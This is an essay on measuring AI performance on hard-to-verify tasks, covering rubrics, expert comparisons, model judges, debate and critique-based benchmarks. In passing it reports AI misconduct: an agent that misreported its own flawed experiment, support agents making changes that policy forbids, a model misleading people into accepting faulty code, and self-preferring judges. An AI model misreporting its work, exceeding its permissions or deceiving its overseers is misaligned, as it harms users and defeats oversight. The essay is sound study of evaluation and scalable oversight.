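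How much a company gains from private testing depends on whether the versions really differ. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes. Each score then has a standard error of about 6 points, and luck will make the best-scoring version look about 13 points better than it is. LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this advantage. If the versions do differ, the company keeps its gain, but the gain is in popularity with LMArena's visitors, which may not matter much to anyone else. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had adapted for conversation took second place. Meta's public version came 32nd when LMArena added it later. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The critics seem right that readers need to know how many versions a company tried.

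Visitors may also reward the look of an answer. In August 2024 LMArena introduced a correction for style, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln(odds that A beats B) = ln(a/b) + g × (difference in style)

The style measures are an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The votes determine the size of each measure's effect, g. Length mattered about eight times as much as any other measure. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B, so the left side is 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that. That leaves 0.16, so A would win about 54 percent of the time if its answers were as long as B's. After the correction, wordy small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

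The correction can also take away credit that a model deserves. Its estimates come from answers that models happened to write, so if some answers are longer because they cover something the others missed, the correction removes part of that advantage as if it were style. The padding experiment for the helpfulness benchmark would avoid this.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

A vote doesn't show why the voter preferred an answer, whereas a rubric is a written list of criteria that states in advance what a good answer needs and how much each part counts. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to score answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practiced in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A grader, in this case an AI model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The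 score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest sum an answer could earn.

Imagine that a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and a physician writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists the symptoms that need urgent care | 10 |
| Asks how old the child is | 5 |
| Uses plain words | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can harm children | −8 |

The highest possible sum is 18. One answer lists the urgent symptoms in medical jargon and meets no other criterion, so it scores 10/18, or 56 percent. A second answer asks the child's age in plain words but leaves out the symptoms, so it scores 8/18, or 44 percent. Another physician, who thinks most parents already know the symptoms, might make listing them worth only 7 points. The second answer would then score higher, with 8/15 against 7/15. The two physicians could still agree on every medical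 fact and on which criteria each answer meets.

A rubric therefore moves judgment to an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the criteria and weights. The advantages are that every answer to a question is held to the same standard and that a reader who objects to the 10 points can recalculate the scores, which isn't possible with a stranger's vote on LMArena.

The last stage, deciding whether an answer meets a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly," also takes judgment. When physicians checked answers against criteria that several of them had agreed on, they agreed with one another about 55 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the type of criterion. If half the answers meet a criterion, chance alone produces 50 percent agreement, so those figures correspond to a kappa between 0.1 and 0.5. These figures don't measure how far physicians would agree on the weights or on which criteria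 to include.

Physicians' own answers, written without AI, scored about 13 percent on HealthBench, while OpenAI's o3 scored 60 percent. Length may explain some of the gap, because the doctors wrote far shorter answers and a rubric that lists a dozen things worth mentioning rewards an answer that mentions all of them. The scores therefore don't establish that o3 gives better advice than a doctor. Someone with a feverish child at night may be better off with three sentences. Evidence of predictive validity would have to come from observing what people do after reading each kind of answer.

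### Comparison with a professional's work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing weights in *GDPval*, another OpenAI benchmark, by asking experts whether they preferred a model's work to a professional's. They chose 44 mainly digital occupations from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design, along with the files needed to do them. A task took a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's without knowing which was which.

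The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time, slightly more than the confident researchers in TASTE. By the same calculation as for TASTE, a model whose work most experts in the occupation preferred on every task would win only about 82 percent of the votes. Ties raise that limit somewhat, but GDPval may have little room to measure further improvement.

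A high win rate also depends on the tasks. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions and the right files, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants and where the files are. In a February 2026 report on "economic value" benchmarks, Epoch AI concluded that models that improve on them will also become more economically useful, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation.

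GDPval's choice of occupations is also open to dispute. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select domains by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so unevenly distributed. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for someone tracking the most expensive models, but GDPval's is more useful to someone who wants to know how AI will affect office workers in general.

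### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI can judge whether work is good enough for its own purposes because it would be the one using it. In an early trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. The Epoch Automation Reports extend this to other people's tasks. For the first report, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

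Epoch graded the results by hand, using rubrics based on what it expects of its employees. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch would be willing to hand the task over. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. A second report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

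A model can average well above half on a rubric and still finish hardly any tasks, because a piece of work usually has to meet all the important criteria before anyone can use it. If a task has ten such criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 65 percent, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. Real criteria aren't independent, so the true rate is probably higher.

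The criteria also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A report like that might still earn points for clear writing and working code, even though that finding is wrong.

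Evaluators can also consider the time people spend checking and correcting a model's work. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours to write. If an AI model drafts it in minutes, but the employee needs three hours to find the faults and five more to correct them, the model has saved two hours. If the report describes an experiment and the experiment itself was flawed, the model may save no time. Once a model's work is reliable enough to use unchecked, it saves nearly all ten hours, so a small rise in the model's score can greatly increase the time saved.

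This has already happened for one task. Epoch removed making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. The result that models passed no task therefore leaves out one that a model could do. The standard may also be strict for a first attempt, since managers often send back employees' drafts, and METR's maintainers turned down some human-written code. Grading employees' first drafts against the same rubrics, without telling the graders who wrote them, would show how far the models fall short of people.

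### LMCA: rating arguments when the conclusion is contested

Epoch can say whether it would use a report, but nobody has comparable authority over whether people have free will. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual, meaning that nobody has access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by considering arguments. They propose having experts rate the arguments, on the theory that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about how good a given argument is. Snoswell and colleagues made a similar proposal for moral reasoning.

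The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset pairs short texts that take a position with critiques of them. One text is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

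Besides the overall score, raters assess six qualities, including how central the attacked point is to the position (centrality), how successfully the critique attacks that point (strength), and whether the critique's claims are correct. Centrality and strength are hard to separate. If a critique shows convincingly that a voting system fails a test that hardly matters, one rater can call it a strong attack on a minor point, and another a weak attack on the claim that the system is good. The researchers therefore advise using only the product of the two ratings.

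To see how far raters agree, four of them independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, under instructions to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself. Afterwards, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This supports the theory, but discussion can produce agreement that the raters would not have reached separately, as it did among the usability specialists.

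A comparison that involved less discussion supports the same conclusion. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, two of the researchers, both rated 209 critiques. On a measure that combines the various scores, the average gap between Oesterheld's ratings and Cooper's first ratings was 0.139. For GPT-5, then the best model, it was 0.208.

By August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI reports a model's LMCA score as 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Rating every argument 0.2 too low doesn't lower a model's score, because correlation ignores uniform differences in strictness. Even a perfect judge would score only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. If each average rating is an argument's true quality plus an independent error, the highest possible correlation is the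 square root of the correlation between two such sets of average ratings. A ceiling of 0.85 implies that two sets would correlate at about 0.72.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example that it never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice. LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index and the others 20 percent each, so the index's estimated ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Models were already close to the ceiling in decision theory, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent correctly, but even the best were well below it on LMCA. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024,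 and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year.

A high LMCA score means agreement with a small group, and mostly with one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments and supplied at least two-thirds of the ratings. A model might also do well without understanding the arguments. In the 2025 version, critiques written by AI models were disproportionately weak, and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong, so a judge that merely recognized the researchers' style would have had an advantage. One could test for this by rewriting all the critiques in the same style and checking whether the models' scores fall.

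Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to assume. One position in the dataset holds that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find that view compelling at first, so a rater might call the critique strong, or might call it weak if they know the objections philosophers have raised to that view. Cooper and colleagues tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on where. They count this among the problems of interpreting a text and its context, which were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements.

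Contested conclusions can also affect the ratings, for example when a critique simply rejects a view that the whole position depends on. The researchers found that this caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but they acknowledge that the result might have been different with other raters.

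## Using AI models as judges

A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. OpenAI uses one to apply HealthBench's criteria, because physicians could hardly recheck them all for every new chatbot. The evaluator writes a prompt with the original request, the output, and a rubric or other instructions for judging it. The model replies in a fixed form, such as "met" or "not met" for each criterion, and a short program turns the replies into a score. To compare two systems, the evaluator puts both outputs into the prompt and asks which is better. Some judges are agents that can open files and run programs before answering.

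A careful evaluator also has people label a sample of the outputs and checks how often the judge agrees with them. If agreement is poor, the evaluator can reword the prompt and try again, but should then collect fresh labels, because a prompt adjusted to fit one set of labels will usually fit a new set less well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that many studies skip the check against human labels.

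### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a preference for an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias is a preference for longer outputs, whether or not the extra words add anything. Self-preference is a judge's preference for its own outputs over equally good or better ones from other sources.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65 percent of cases and chose whichever answer came first in 30 percent. They also padded answers with reworded copies of points already in them. GPT-4 preferred the padded version 9 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred it 91 percent of the time.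 GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human raters did, but the researchers thought they had too little data to call this self-preference.

Those models are long out of date, so the figures don't show how large the biases are now. At least self-preference persisted in Epoch AI's November 2026 trial, where Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Without people who can say which work is better, it is hard to tell such a preference from a consistent standard. For example, a model that treats a summary table as essential will include one in its own reports and credit other reports that have one.

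If the evaluator randomizes the order of the outputs, position bias only adds noise, and running each comparison in both orders removes most of that noise. Length bias and self-preference are more harmful because they favor particular systems, and more comparisons won't cancel them out. The padding experiment can expose length bias. Using judges from several companies reduces self-preference, although models trained on much of the same text may share preferences.

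### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often AI agents can do freelance work well enough for a client to accept it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a set of 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total, selected from 550 collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project required a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another required a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The index excludes work that requires talking to the client and work whose results take a long time to appear.

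Trained experts judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. Three raters judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports 94.4 percent agreement between raters, but raters who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time anyway. If each rater passed 5 percent of projects at random, two of them would agree on 90.5 percent. At that pass rate, 94.4 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.41.

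At release in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects. The most common faults were amateurish quality and incomplete work, such as videos that broke off early. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

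Part of the rise to 15.8 percent came from a better setup for the agents. The original agents could spend at most $30 per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which improved the results.

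### An automated judge for freelance work

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge for the index. This was an AI agent that opened both deliverables, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center set the judge's passing threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched that of the human raters. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

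| Models | Human raters | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Some algebra shows what went wrong. Let t be the share of projects on which human raters accept the AI's work. Suppose the judge passes a share h of the acceptable work and a share f of the unacceptable work. Then

judge's pass rate = h × t + f × (1 − t)

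The judge passed at most about 3 percent of the earlier models' unacceptable work, because that alone would account for every project it passed. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, but only 6.25 percent were acceptable. Even if it passed all the acceptable ones, it must also have passed at least 12.4 percent of the unacceptable ones ((17.9 − 6.25) / 93.75). So the judge passed unacceptable work at least four times as often as before. The threshold had compensated for the judge's error rate on the earlier models, and that rate changed with the new ones.

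The likely reason is that the newer models' failures were more convincing. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have rendered the picture from was misshapen and had no surface detail. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. Today's agents are still weak at operating such software, so the judge had some of the same weaknesses as the agents it was judging.

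Even so, the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Models that did more acceptable work also produced more convincing failures, so both parts of the judge's total rose together. But a model that was unusually good at making unacceptable work look finished could rank above a better one. The judge also didn't clearly separate the two newer models. Its rates correspond to 43 and 45 of the 240 projects, while people accepted 15 and 20. The center concludes that such a judge is useful for following relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work AI can do. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

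### Stricter prompts and research proposals

A judge's pass rate also depends on the wording of its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in a research proposal could properly test its hypothesis. The proposals came from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and selected because their reviewers had closely agreed on their soundness. The reviewers had rated 641 of the papers sound and 458 weak. An AI model turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the research plan and leaving out the results.

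The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% |

On a set with equal numbers of sound and weak proposals, the models would have been right about 59 percent of the time with the standard prompt and 58 percent with the strict one. The strict prompt made them approve fewer proposals but did not, on average, make them better at telling good from bad. GPT-5.4 did best with the standard prompt, at 70 percent, but rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve with the strict prompt, from 63 to 69 percent. A model's estimate of the share of sound proposals can therefore depend heavily on how the prompt is worded.

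The labels may exaggerate the models' errors. The reviewers had read the complete papers, so a low rating may reflect disappointing results that nobody could have foreseen from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that the researchers considered weak. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and TASTE's researchers hardly agreed before discussion, so some of the remaining errors may be the researchers' own.

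### Consistent but wrong

Model judges can be far more consistent than people without being more accurate. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations for airlines and shops from the benchmark tau2-bench. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the company's database afterwards with the correct final state. A company serving real customers has no list of correct final states, so it typically has a model judge read the transcript instead. Im's judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it assessed the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of conversations.

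In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that can't be canceled under the airline's policy. The agent cancels it anyway. The conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it. Two people labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which an agent had made a change that the policy forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when Im gave it the policy or the full transcript. A judge based on a stronger model passed 6. When given the policy, the stronger judge failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that agents had handled correctly.

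A simple rule without AI also caught all 11. It compares whether the task required a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule has an unfair advantage because the benchmark specifies whether a change was required, which a real company would have to work out. It would also miss an agent that canceled the wrong reservation. Eleven cases are too few for precise error rates, but other research suggests a similar conclusion. Im cites a finding that when an agent's final answer was correct, judges noticed only 45 percent of the faults in the steps leading to it.

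A program can check whether an agent changed the database. It seems best to check such facts that way and use a model judge only for the rest, such as whether the agent explained a refusal kindly.

### The alternative annotator test

Suppose a newspaper wants a model to replace the editors who label comments as toxic. The newspaper can't decide based only on how often the model agrees with the editors, because 80 percent agreement may be poor on an easy task but excellent on a hard one. Calderon and colleagues propose the alternative annotator test, which checks whether the model agrees with the other raters as well as a human rater does. The test requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

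Suppose three editors and the model label the same 100 comments. The evaluator leaves out one editor and checks, for each comment, whether the model or that editor agrees more closely with the other two. Ties count for both. The model does at least as well as the editor on 84 comments, and the editor does at least as well as the model on 90. The model is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the evaluator grants it an allowance set in advance, for example 15 points. The model beats this editor if its 84 percent exceeds 75 percent (90 − 15) by more than chance would explain. The evaluator repeats the comparison for each editor, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

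Calderon and colleagues tried six models with several kinds of prompt, and on nine of ten datasets at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Counting a dataset if any combination passed is generous, but the result shows that a model can sometimes do a rater's job.

Passing the test shows only that the model judges about as well as the editors, who may not be good judges. If the editors decided by tossing coins, a model that also tossed coins would agree with them as much as they agreed with one another, and it would pass, given the allowance and enough comments. The evaluator should therefore publish the result together with how much the editors agreed with one another. The test also can't reveal mistakes that the model and the editors share.

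### Several defensible ratings

Human labels can mislead an evaluator even when every rater is careful. Luke Guerdan and colleagues studied this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). A rater may think a comment could fairly be called either toxic or harmless, but most labeling forms accept only one answer. People and models may then tend to pick different answers even when they consider the same ones defensible.

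Suppose that out of 100 comments, 60 are clear and 40 could go either way. The human raters choose "toxic" when in doubt. Judge A gets all 60 clear comments right but chooses "harmless" when in doubt. Judge B gets 12 of the clear comments wrong but, like the raters, chooses "toxic" when in doubt.

| | Agreement with the raters' single answers | Share of defensible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60% | 100% |
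| Judge B | 88% | 88% |

An evaluator who asks each rater for a single answer will select Judge B, even though only Judge B makes real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider defensible, which would show that Judge A is better. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that the usual method could select judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected by their method.

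A newspaper may still need one answer for each comment. If its policy is to remove comments whenever there is doubt, Judge A's habit is a fault. But the newspaper could put that policy in the prompt, and Judge A might then follow it. An evaluator who has marked all the defensible answers can see that Judge A needs this instruction and doesn't have to be replaced.

### The circularity argument

Evaluators trust a model judge because it agrees with people. But they often want one for work that people judge unreliably or lack the ability to judge. In those cases, agreement is weak evidence, since the judge may share people's mistakes. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because either side may be wrong. So it seems evaluators can validate a judge only on tasks that people could judge reliably without it.

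That conclusion is too strong. Raters can assess freelance projects well, and the only difficulty is the time and money it takes. An AI judge that matched them would be useful, and validating it against their verdicts would not be circular. When people are merely inconsistent, evaluators can still test a judge against the average of many raters. And if the question is whether a customer wants the shoe shop's offer, the judge only has to predict the customer's verdict.

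The argument does hold when the work is too hard for raters to assess or when they make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues' programming model misled people into accepting faulty programs. An evaluator who validated a judge against those people's ratings would have given the judge credit for accepting the same programs.

One proposed solution is to calibrate the judge on easier cases, where people are reliable, and then trust it on harder ones. The Center for AI Safety's experiment directly tested something similar, and the calibration failed on the next models. A better test gives people a task that they can't do unaided but that experts can. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study of this kind by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question an AI model gave more accurate answers than either the people or the model alone. This is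 encouraging, but it can't establish that the method will work when no expert knows the answer.

### Critique and debate

Another approach is to have a model point out faults, so that a person has to check only specific claims. In a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws in summaries than people who didn't. The summaries were fairly simple, however. Recchia and colleagues note that for harder work, experts would have to verify the flaws before anyone could tell whether the critiques were sound.

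In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. This should help the judge if refuting a false claim is easier than defending one. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without any help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. The judges were generally more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer.

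The judges in Khan's experiment were at a disadvantage only because the researchers had hidden the stories from them, and debate may work less well when the subject is too difficult for the judge to understand. A debater may also recognize the right answer without being able to explain it, and so do better by defending a wrong answer that is easier to argue for. Recchia and colleagues add that most studies record whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they have found the fault. They built five datasets, on subjects from medicine to the constructed language Lojban, in which experts have marked the errors, so that researchers can check whether judges find them.

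### Critique-resilient benchmarking

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, drop the requirement that anyone know the right answer. In their method, an answer counts as correct if no critic can point to a specific error that a judge confirms. It works in these steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. If another model shows that the question is badly posed or the answer is wrong, the question is out.
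2. The other model answers the question.
3. The question's author either accepts that answer or names a specific error in it, such as a counterexample or an invalid step.
4. The two models may debate the alleged error, and a panel of other models votes on whether it is real. If the panel isn't unanimous, a person decides.

The person only has to judge whether one step of a proof follows from the one before. A version of the Bradley–Terry model then turns the outcomes into scores for the AI models.

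Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. The scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions. To imitate outmatched people, they also had weak models decide the disputes. GPT-3.5, which could write a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, agreed with the human verdicts 93 percent of the time. Replacing the people with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o barely changed the ranking.

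This is good evidence that judging a specific objection can be much easier than solving the problem. It is weaker evidence that the method can tell the best models apart, because the eight models ranged from very weak to very strong and the top four scored close together. People also never see a dispute in which the whole panel is wrong. An answer that survives today's critics may still contain an error that a better critic would find.

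The method depends on errors that someone can demonstrate. A critic can prove that a short story gives its heroine two different birthdays, but can't prove to a reader who was moved by the story that it is mawkish. Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn against extending the method to fields where errors can't be demonstrated. They leave open whether it could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

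## What hard-to-judge tasks do to estimates of AI progress and safety

Most public estimates of what AI can do rest on benchmarks. Evaluators want to run benchmarks automatically and often, and Epoch AI points out that this limits benchmarks to clean, closed-ended tasks. They rarely include a task that takes an expert an afternoon to grade. If models are worse at such tasks, a benchmark's average score overstates how well they would do a whole job.

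Suppose a program can grade half the tasks in a job, and a model succeeds at 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, or 55 percent overall. On a benchmark that draws nine tenths of its tasks from the half a program can grade, the model will score 75 percent. A year later the two rates are 90 and 50 percent, so the model can do 70 percent of the job and scores 86 percent on the benchmark. The benchmark overstated the model's ability both times but understated its progress, since the score rose 11 points while the share of the job the model can do rose 15. So a benchmark's bias toward tasks a program can grade is not, by itself, a reason to think that progress is slower than it looks.

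The bias probably grows with the length of the task. A month's work on a program usually includes deciding what to build, and few such projects come with a test of whether the decision was good. The long tasks that do have a test are unrepresentative, and they suit AI agents unusually well because an agent that can run the test can keep trying until it passes. The low acceptance rates in METR's code reviews and on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation, though human graders may also be stricter than tests.

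### Judged tasks from ordinary work

One way to collect more of the missing tasks is to take them from work engineers are already doing. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes a few lines about what the change should achieve. Afterwards, an AI model turns the notes and the finished work into full instructions and a list of grading conditions, and the engineer checks both. An agent then attempts the task using the saved copy and the instructions, and either a model judge or the engineer grades the result.

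It is sensible to spend no more on grading than it cost to have a person do the task once. If the engineer who did the task took ten hours and needs half an hour to grade each attempt, that budget covers 20 attempts. Half an hour may be enough, because someone who has just solved the problem knows where the difficulties are and only has to decide whether the agent's work could have replaced their own.

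The engineer wrote the first notes before knowing what the job involved, but the full instructions draw on everything learned since. The agent therefore skips much of finding out what to do, which may have been the hardest part to judge. Engineers may also mark down a good solution because it differs from theirs. The method doesn't help much with strategy memos or exploratory research, which even the people who wrote them find hard to grade. Evaluators can test some of the same skills indirectly by setting a large project with a clear goal that an agent can reach only by prioritizing well.

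### Verifier's law

Tasks that are cheap to grade are also cheap to train on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei makes this into a law about AI progress. The argument has three steps:

1. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Every attempt therefore needs a score.
2. A procedure can score attempts at a checkable task quickly, cheaply and in large numbers.
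3. AI therefore improves fastest at checkable tasks.

As a result, Wei expects a "jagged edge" of ability, with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions to a problem, scores them and tries to improve on the best. It can usefully concentrate on a single unsolved problem only because a program can score every guess.

Wei also argues from history, noting that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei says, such a benchmark would struggle to become popular.

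The law concerns how much time and money it takes to score a result, and human judgment can require little of either. Hotmail's volunteers needed only a moment to label a message, and their labels were enough to train a filter that adapted to each volunteer. A shortage of time or money also seems the easiest obstacle to overcome. A reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are merely slow or expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds.

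Some people draw the stronger conclusion that AI will remain poor at judgment-dependent tasks. This conclusion requires further premises: most skills take practice, AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most kinds of work, simulations can't supply that data because only real customers can show what they want, and skill at mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to such work.

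### Signs of progress on judged tasks

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that this confuses being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. If the trend since 2023 continues, then in the first half of 2028 models will match human experts at rating the philosophical arguments in LMCA. On a benchmark of legal work from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous authors more than half the time.

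Todd argues that tasks are verifiable to different degrees, and that the usual training methods still work on less verifiable tasks, only more slowly. In Todd's view, models also apply some of what they learn on more verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

The examples are good evidence that models haven't stalled on such tasks. But somebody found a way to measure each one, so they may not represent the tasks that nobody has measured. Preferring a passage in a quiz is also very different from enjoying a whole novel. The evidence on research taste conflicts. Models improved fast when Sherburn measured the computing time their experiments saved, but they hardly beat chance at choosing between TASTE's proposals.

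Pass/fail grading can also hide progress. In an informal experiment, 12 models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 each tried three times to reproduce a 2018 study of debate. In that study, a small neural network has to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, which two debaters take turns revealing. One debater argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The models had been improving since GPT-3.5 on a list of 14 requirements for a correct program. But almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and all three of GPT-5.6's succeeded, so pass/fail grades make the ability seem to appear suddenly. A missing minus sign caused some of the later failures by making the lying debater cooperate with the honest one.

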